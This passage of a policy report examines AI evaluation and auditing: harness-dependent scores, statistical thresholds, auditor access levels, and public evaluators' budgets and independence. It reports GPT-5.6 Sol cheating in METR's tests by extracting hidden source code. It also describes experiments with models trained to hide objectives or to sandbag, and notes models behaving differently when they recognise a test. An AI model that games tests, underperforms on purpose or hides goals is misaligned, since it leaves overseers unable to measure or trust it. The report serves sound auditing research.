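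Both scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers' models. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with Astra, which makes it more relevant to an auditor worried about misuse.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a huge improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the score tripled after the company turned on retained reasoning and compression.

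Testers sometimes have to decide what counts as success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

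METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting attempts with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but this removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

Each way of scoring cheating is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Finding a way around the test is also a skill, which matters a lot in a study of hacking. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's usual method and above it under the other two, so the law would also need to specify how to score cheating.

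METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far more capable than its best rivals and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is sensible expert judgment, but it depends partly on the developer's own results, and a court might find it harder to review than a score.

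### What ten attempts can show about a 50 percent threshold

Suppose a rule applies to any model that can take over a test network in at least half of its attempts. In UK AISI's tests on "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts are too few to conclude that the April version was below the threshold or that the May version was above it.

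The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit a result. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, which gives 0.11 and 0.60. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, roughly 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula gives these results for a threshold of 50 percent:

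| Successes | 95% interval | Position relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Undecided |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | Undecided |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | Undecided |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | Above |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2% to 69% | Just above |

If a model succeeds in 2 to 8 of ten attempts, the result does not establish whether its success rate is above or below the threshold. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time needs about 100 attempts before the interval lies entirely above the threshold. That need not be expensive, since 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 at $168 each, the cost of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

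A law could also specify who bears the burden of proof, which would often matter more than the exact threshold. If officials must prove that a model succeeds more than 50 percent of the time, 6 successes in 10 attempts would be too little evidence to apply the rule. If the developer must instead prove that the rate is below 50 percent, even 3 successes in 10 would not exempt the model.

A 50 percent threshold may be too high for hacking, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. Even at a success rate of 11 percent, the lower end of the April interval, ten independent attempts would give about a two in three chance of at least one success. The April result was therefore already strong evidence of danger to a network like the simulated one.

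The interval covers only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same task. It does not show how the model would do on a different network, or correct for a poor harness. NIST's publication AI 800-3 separates these kinds of uncertainty. As ExecutiveGov explains, accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and each needs its own calculation. NIST tried a statistical method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that it often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A threshold for a model's general ability requires the estimate for the wider population of questions, which is usually less certain.

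### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

AI 800-2, the CAISI draft on automated benchmark evaluations, deals with many of these problems. Its three parts cover objectives and the choice of benchmarks, how to run the tests, and how to analyse and report the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, the draft advises evaluators to use canary strings, unique sequences of characters that help them check whether a model saw the test material in training. It also advises them to record settings such as reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

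The ARC-AGI-3 results show why that record is useful, because a reader who sees only "62.7 percent" cannot tell how much the settings mattered. The draft also covers budgets, such as a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. Giving every model the same limit makes comparisons fairer, but it can hide what a model could do with a larger budget, which a determined attacker could pay for.

The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. For now, a developer who disputes a government score can cite the draft as a description of good practice, but not as a binding standard.

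### From a score to real-world harm

A benchmark can be valid, clean and precise and still predict harm poorly. A model's skill in chemistry leads to harm only if someone wants to misuse it, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials, carries out the physical work and avoids being caught. A test of written answers covers only a small part of that process. The NAAIMES guidance lists evaluations that cover more of it, including propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. In August 2026, NIST published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems.

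Uplift studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they need volunteers, supervision and time, and it would be unethical to let volunteers make a real weapon. A government that waited for proof of harm would often act too late.

A benchmark is best used as a trigger for closer study. A high score would lead to expert review or an uplift study, and officials would decide about restrictions afterwards. Executive Order 14409 already uses its threshold somewhat like this. Because a false alarm leads only to more testing, the trigger can be set much lower than a threshold for a ban.

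Suppose a rule applies to models that succeed at least half the time. If officials looked more closely only after 5 or more successes in 10 attempts, they would miss a model with a true success rate of 50 percent about 38 percent of the time. If they did so after 2 or more successes, they would miss it only about 1 percent of the time, but they would also look more closely at about a quarter of models with a true rate of 10 percent.

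Those figures are accurate only if the harness doesn't limit the model's performance. GPT-6 Astra would not have reached a trigger set at 70 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, but would have reached it at every level of reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter.

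## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

An auditor can score a model on a benchmark with query access alone. Developers are reluctant to also share weights, training records or staff time, so it matters which of these an auditor needs. Researchers have begun to test this by planting faults in models and giving auditors different amounts of access. Their results suggest that queries are often enough to measure how a model behaves on average, but are much less reliable for finding something a model has been trained to conceal.

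### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrowed their main terms from software testing. Black-box access is query access. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, and white-box access opens all of it. They also coined "outside-the-box" access for training data, documentation, internal test results and similar records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divided these levels more finely, and Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and staff interviews. Together they give roughly this list:

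| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered queries | Use the product as customers do | What can an ordinary user get from the model? |
| Unfiltered queries | Query a version without refusals or filters, and read its written reasoning | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Partial internals | See the probabilities behind each word and some internal states, and train the model on new examples | Does the model have abilities that prompts do not bring out? |
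| Full internals | Read and change the weights and all internal states | Does the model contain a concealed behaviour? |
| Records and staff | Read training and test records, and interview employees | Did the developer do what it claims to have done? |

An auditor can have the last kind of access without the others, and vice versa. CAISI had the full weights of GLM-5.2, but downloading a model does not give an auditor its training records or access to its developer's staff. METR had nearly the reverse. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it query their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR does not list weights among what it received.

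Charnock and colleagues propose basing an auditor's access on how much a model's capabilities have increased. A minor update would need only queries and basic information, a significant jump would need access to some of the model's internals, and a step change would need full access. But nobody knows how big the jump is until somebody has tested the model. An auditor could start with queries, but would need a right to more access if the results were worrying.

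Access also includes time with the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### The case against relying on queries

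When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, worked with queries and a few documents. One of the paper's objections is that there are too many possible inputs to test. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a prompt of only 20 tokens can take 10^100 forms, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Queries also do not let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, so it can be hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

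*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended query access as the necessary minimum. Queries carry fewer risks for the developer, and the answers show how the system would behave in use, which a document about the system might not. The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary but insufficient. Neither settled whether auditors with deeper access actually find more. Casper and colleagues listed the techniques that each level of access makes possible, but an auditor who uses those techniques may still find nothing.

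In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of how much access an auditor needs. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the trainers want), and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams that did not know the objective looked for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team with only query access failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded.

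This result is suggestive, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the query-only team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The experiment also cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data if the teams that had one also had the other.

### What later experiments found

AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made it possible to repeat the exercise thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained each behaviour into four copies by different methods, for 56 models in all, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses.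 It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools, all of which used queries, raised that to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. In the most successful one, a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format. The same technique without the second model was no better than chat, so most of the gain came from the effort that went into the queries.

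Tools that read or changed the models' internal states did less well. On models that were fairly easy to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more robustly against confessing, they lowered it by three or four points. One tool was meant to make the models more honest, but they then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. The auditor was easily distracted by extra access that it could in principle have ignored.

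AuditBench does not overturn the Anthropic result. Its investigator had no access to the training data, which may have helped the human teams most. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a better one might make better use of internal evidence. An auditor with only a customer's account would still have to ask the developer for a less restricted interface, because the best query tools need controls that an ordinary chat window lacks.

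UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested auditors on a different problem, sandbagging, in which a model does worse in a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team of three or four people tried to identify them. The auditors first had 160 person-hours, during which they could question the models and read their internal states, but not train them. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

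Training was still the most useful form of access. After training on a single correct answer from the test, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter much to an auditor who only needs to know whether a model can reach a threshold, because the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for their own reasons may be harder to restore than models that researchers trained to underperform.

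Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for missing access in other ways. They varied the depth of access ℓ, the number of queries n and the size p of the small neural network that did the auditing. For each combination, they recorded P(ℓ, n, p), the best audit quality they could reach. Two combinations with the same P give equally good audits, so if one has less access and more queries than the other, comparing them shows how many extra queries make up for the missing access.

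The rate depended on the task:

- To measure how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and computing mattered more than access.
- To detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculation) was crucial. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditing network had not seen in training, but more computing did.

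Simple statistics explain most of the first result. The auditor is estimating the difference between two groups' average predictions. With n queries split evenly between the groups and yes-or-no predictions, the standard error of that difference is at most about 1/√n. A hundred queries give a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, and 10,000 queries reduce it to 1 point, without access to the model's internals. No such formula applies to a concealed behaviour, because an auditor can send thousands of queries on the wrong subject and learn nothing about it.

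Queries can work well for auditing small medical models with limited input. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) built 32 models that predict stroke outcomes from 25 facts about a patient, and planted one flaw in each of 24. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A typical audit took 16 minutes. Giving Astra the weights of two models without planted flaws hardly improved its description of them. The companion study *Computation, not weight access* (2026) also concluded that such an audit would not require a vendor to disclose its weights.

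Astra also raised many doubtful alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those were real but small irregularities, though 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A short script written for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws, so the AI was useful mainly because nobody had to tell it what to look for. These results probably do not carry over to a frontier model, which accepts any text as input and can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

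### How much more a model can do with a better test

Deeper access is one way to avoid underestimating a model, and better elicitation is another. UK AISI has measured how much it matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit an answer again and again. Six models took the five benchmarks below, which cover mathematics, expert knowledge, programming and medicine:

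| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
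| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they cannot be added together. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Repeated answers also inflate a model's score somewhat, because one correct submission counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Whether an auditor should give this feedback depends on the threat. A hacker usually learns at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a chemical synthesis may find out much later, or never. A chemistry test with instant feedback would therefore probably overstate the danger.

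On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimums. Newer models also tended to gain more from large token budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A fixed token limit would therefore hide more of the improvement with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets.

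Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially higher token limit brought only a negligible improvement for one model on the Cybench hacking tasks, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. The model could not do those tasks and used up whatever tokens it had.

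Removing a model's safeguards serves a different purpose from increasing the budget, because it shows whether the model can do what it refused to do. The model's written reasoning can also show whether it failed at a task or deliberately did not attempt it.

Neither method fully corrects for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can already behave differently when they recognise a test, and Apollo Research raised this as a possible reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

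### Planted flaws and real audits

All the experiments on hidden faults rely on somebody knowing the answer, which makes their results measurable but is also the main way they differ from a real audit. A real auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is clean or the search was poor. When Astra reported problems that did not exist, Liu and Yang could catch the mistakes by running a check on a small model, but checking a false alarm about a frontier model could take skilled staff several days.

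Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely. But the models in the sandbagging game were made by people trying to defeat the auditors, and accidental faults might be easier to spot than those. Nobody knows which kind of test model is the better guide to a frontier model. The AuditBench and sandbagging results both come mainly from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than the models governments now worry about.

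Laboratory experiments also don't test how a commercial developer would behave under audit. The people who built the models cooperated with the referees, handed over what the rules required and had no product to launch. A company might provide the wrong version of its model by mistake, interpret the agreed scope narrowly, or lack the staff to answer questions.

Some audit questions concern the company rather than the model. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks of automated research using non-public evidence, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Querying a model could not have produced that material. An outsider can check some of it against other evidence but has to take a good deal on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and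 auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Developers' objections and secure access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards. Training records contain trade secrets, and an evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Audit results can also be hazardous, since a list of working jailbreaks is useful to criminals. Supervising auditors also takes staff away from other work.

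The strength of these objections depends on the level of access. Queries can leak information about a model's design, and competitors can train their own models on the answers, but a vetted auditor adds little to these risks because developers already sell queries to millions of customers. The objection to sharing weights is much stronger, though auditors seldom need a copy of them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This would allow nearly all the techniques that having a copy would.

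For protecting records, Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where auditors read sensitive documents in a supervised room and use accounts that expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures do less to protect hazardous results, which the auditor must store. In October 2026 UK AISI described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained. Some developers clearly find the risk acceptable, since Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute for joint research.

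Auditors also have secrets to protect, especially their held-out questions. The European Commission can have a developer turn off logging to protect them, but must then trust that the developer has complied. A technical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while programs use it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the questions, and neither sees what the other put in.

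OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with public institutes. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI that used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions. In a later trial, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing non-profit, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the secrecy of the prompts and responses depended on the enclaves' isolation working as designed.

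This is progress for held-out tests, and NIST is now working with OpenMined on similar evaluations. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model, and the evaluators had a confidential form of query access. The same technology would have to do much more to support a test in which an agent attacks a simulated network for 15 hours, or an auditor's examination of internal states. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy tools still had to become more efficient at large computations, and that enclaves required all parties to be online at the same time. Staff interviews cannot take place in an enclave, so a full audit would still need confidentiality agreements and some work on site.

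## Budgets, staff, computing and independence of public evaluators

An auditor with a legal right to inspect everything inside a model still needs skilled staff, computing power and time to test it. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and several times as many staff. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but its staff have many duties besides testing.

### Money

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In July, Transformer had put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios are probably right, because they are based on different sets of funds.

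The $10 million that Congress appropriates is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000". Transformer counted about $15 million because it added half of a one-time $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which it says CAISI receives over two years. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) dates the award to July 2024.

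On the British side, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT, planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025-26 and £60 million in each of the four years after that. The New York Times used an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound in May 2026. At that rate, these figures reproduce both ratios:

| Source of the ratio | CAISI | Probable figure for UK AISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
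| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million, appropriation only | £60 million, or $80 million (2026-27) | 8.0 |
| Transformer, July 2026 | $15 million, with the fund's money | £66 million, or $88 million (2025-26) | 5.9 |

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) makes a third, misleading comparison between £360 million of British government backing and CAISI's $10 million for the year, which suggests a ratio of 48 to 1. The £360 million must cover several years, because DSIT's plan for the five years to 2029-30 totals only £306 million.

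Neither budget is growing. CAISI's predecessor already had up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Congress turned down a request for another $10 million. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* raised UK AISI's research budget for that year to £69 million. The planned £60 million is therefore a 13 percent cut, followed by three years without an increase for inflation.

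The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. (*NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the new total as $28 million.) This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half. Even if Congress agreed, UK AISI would have about three times as much money as CAISI.

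Members of the House had also urged appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in June, would authorise $20 million for CAISI, and the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Under either measure, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. In November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million.

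These totals also overstate what UK AISI spends on testing, because it does its own research and says it has put more than £15 million into grants. UK AISI announced that one grant programme, the Alignment Project, had reached £27 million by February 2026, including partners' contributions. Research funding therefore accounts for some of the gap between UK AISI and CAISI.

### Staff, pay and facilities

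UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Transformer wrote that month that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If both sources counted the same kinds of employee, CAISI had around 30 people. NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all of its AI work, not only CAISI's.

The 34 new posts in the budget request would roughly double CAISI's staff. They include five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST assumes that a quarter of the new staff time will go unfilled in the first year, so the 34 posts amount to 25 full-time workers. Pay and benefits would take up $5.1 million of the extra $16 million. Most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment, communications and utilities.

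Most of the new American scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. UK AISI can pay staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, about $195,000. AI companies pay far more. The New York Times reports that many of the British staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Staff who see the job as temporary eventually leave, taking their knowledge of how to test the latest models with them.

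Many staff also come from the companies whose models they test. Ian Hogarth, who helped found the institute and now chairs it, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The sale dealt with his financial conflict of interest, at considerable cost to him. Conflicts arising from friendships and the prospect of returning to industry are harder to remove, and a public evaluator that refused to hire from the laboratories would struggle to find enough people who understand frontier models.

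The EU AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, according to Agence Europe. This figure is not comparable with the British one because the Office also handles copyright disclosures, codes of practice and fines. The Office can appoint outside experts to run tests, so it is less limited by its headcount than CAISI is.

Spending on computing is harder to compare because UK AISI's allocation is a single total and the American request has no separate line for computing. CAISI rents cloud servers for at least some of its tests. The European Commission can require a developer to give it access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, which should reduce its own need for hardware.

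Both institutes depend on other government agencies for secure facilities. UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. CAISI is part of a civilian measurement institute, and the NSA owns the classified hacking benchmark. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

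None of this measures how good the evaluations are. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, a safeguard that costs almost nothing. UK AISI, which has several times as much money, misconfigured part of its Zero Energy network.

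Counts of completed work are also a poor guide to which evaluator is more productive. DSIT reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026. But one model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can be a two-day run of public benchmarks or a month of work on a simulated network.

### What one evaluation costs

A typical run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These sums are small for a national government, but they add up when a laboratory has to repeat each test many times on several models.

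*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Costs can also fall. The newer of the two Astra models solved the same network for 61 percent less than the older one. But once a model always solves a network, evaluators build a longer one, and the model uses more tokens on it.

The other main costs are for people:

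- **A human baseline.** Somebody has to pay experts to do the same task, so that a score means something. UK AISI's estimate for "The Last Ones" was 20 hours of expert work. Five hackers at $200 an hour would cost $20,000 for one attempt each.
- **New questions.** If writing and reviewing a held-out chemistry question takes six hours of expert time at $100 an hour, a set the size of DualChem's 600 costs $360,000.
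- **A controlled study.** Suppose 100 novices each spend 40 paid hours on laboratory tasks, half of them with a model's help. At $30 an hour, their pay alone is $120,000, before any supervisors, materials or laboratory space.

The hourly rates and the hours per question are assumptions, as are several entries in the following budget. It covers one pre-deployment evaluation of hacking and chemistry, without a controlled study:

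| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 people for 5 weeks, at NIST's $143,913 salary plus 37% for benefits | $152,000 |
| Overheads | Half of staff costs, for management, offices and secure systems | $76,000 |
| Agent runs | 200 runs at GPT-6 Astra's $429 | $86,000 |
| New questions | 100 questions, 6 hours each at $100 an hour | $60,000 |
| Human baseline | 5 experts for 20 hours at $200 an hour | $20,000 |
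| Total | | about $390,000 |

The 37 percent for benefits comes from NIST's own request. As a rough check on the total, CAISI's 40 evaluations took about two years, which at $10 million a year averages at most about $500,000 each, though many were probably smaller than this one and the centre had other work to pay for.

If CAISI spent its whole appropriation on evaluations like this, it could afford about 25 a year. If the cost of the agent runs tripled over a year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found, that number would fall to about 18. If the cost rose eighteenfold, it would fall to about five. A flat budget that looks adequate now could therefore become much too small within a year or two, and how soon depends mostly on how long the test tasks get.

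Developers sometimes give auditors free access, which would remove most of the cost of the agent runs but also let developers decide how many tokens the auditor gets. Developers can't as easily limit an evaluator that can pay for its own computing, at least once a model is on sale.

### Time with the model

Money cannot make up for a short access period. If the model were as slow as GPT-6 Astra, the median agent run in the budget above would take 42.6 hours, and all 200 runs would take about 18 days with 20 running at a time. In one week, the same setup would complete about 60 runs, with no time left to fix a faulty test and start again.

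UK AISI and Apollo Research had even less time than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 200 runs would fit within the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, and within the American order's maximum of 30 days if the developer granted all of it. But 20 business days would leave little time to design new tests in response to a surprise.

Public evaluators can work quickly when the tests already exist. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, although it had received access earlier. Security experts cited the findings widely, and The New York Times reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was about as quick, but narrower.

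UK AISI did not finish testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it lacked a proper chance to test the final version before release. Money was probably not the obstacle, since on the assumptions above, four specialists working for another two weeks would have cost about $45,000 with overheads.

UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times. They can find that a safeguard fails, but even with more time they may have to leave it to the developer to work out why.

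### CAISI and the White House

Developers do not pay CAISI and cannot fire its director, but the administration can. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director of CAISI.

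Publication stopped in the same period. In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a website section about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The instruction to stop publishing model assessments followed in June.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. An informal reporting line is hard to document, so the account relies on those two people, though it is consistent with the rest of the year's events.

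Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons and could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a matter of national security that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

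The treatment of Burns suggests that political pressure could also work against a company. An administration that dislikes a company could want the company's models to look more dangerous than they are, or could use an accurate finding against it while ignoring the same finding about a rival. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result to help or hurt a company, but outsiders could not tell if someone did while the centre publishes nothing.

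Others argue that working more closely with the president's staff could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is a good case for this, because technical reports achieve very little if they don't reach the people who influence the president. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted them over the summer, and Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. People close to the president fought over it among themselves.

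Britain offers some support for the same view. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI in May 2026, and the institute appears to have more influence across its government than CAISI has across its own. However, her two roles were public, and the institute went on publishing. Being close to power is much less worrying when outsiders can compare the evaluators' findings with the politicians' decisions. CAISI has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing in the same year, so its critics have the stronger case for now.

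The halt also conflicts with what the administration told Congress it would do with the money. NIST's budget request measures CAISI's performance by the number of published reports on frontier models, and $5 million of the increase is for research and for publishing such evaluations. The target for fiscal 2027 is eight reports with the extra money and four without it. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so a lasting ban would make CAISI miss even the lower target. (A count of reports is a weak measure of quality anyway, because eight shallow reports would satisfy it as well as eight thorough ones.)

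Some of the companies being tested want a stronger centre. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, wonders what role is left for government testing if the administration also encourages the largest companies to build their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms. One answer is that a public evaluator can test models without being hired by the developer, though it still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release.

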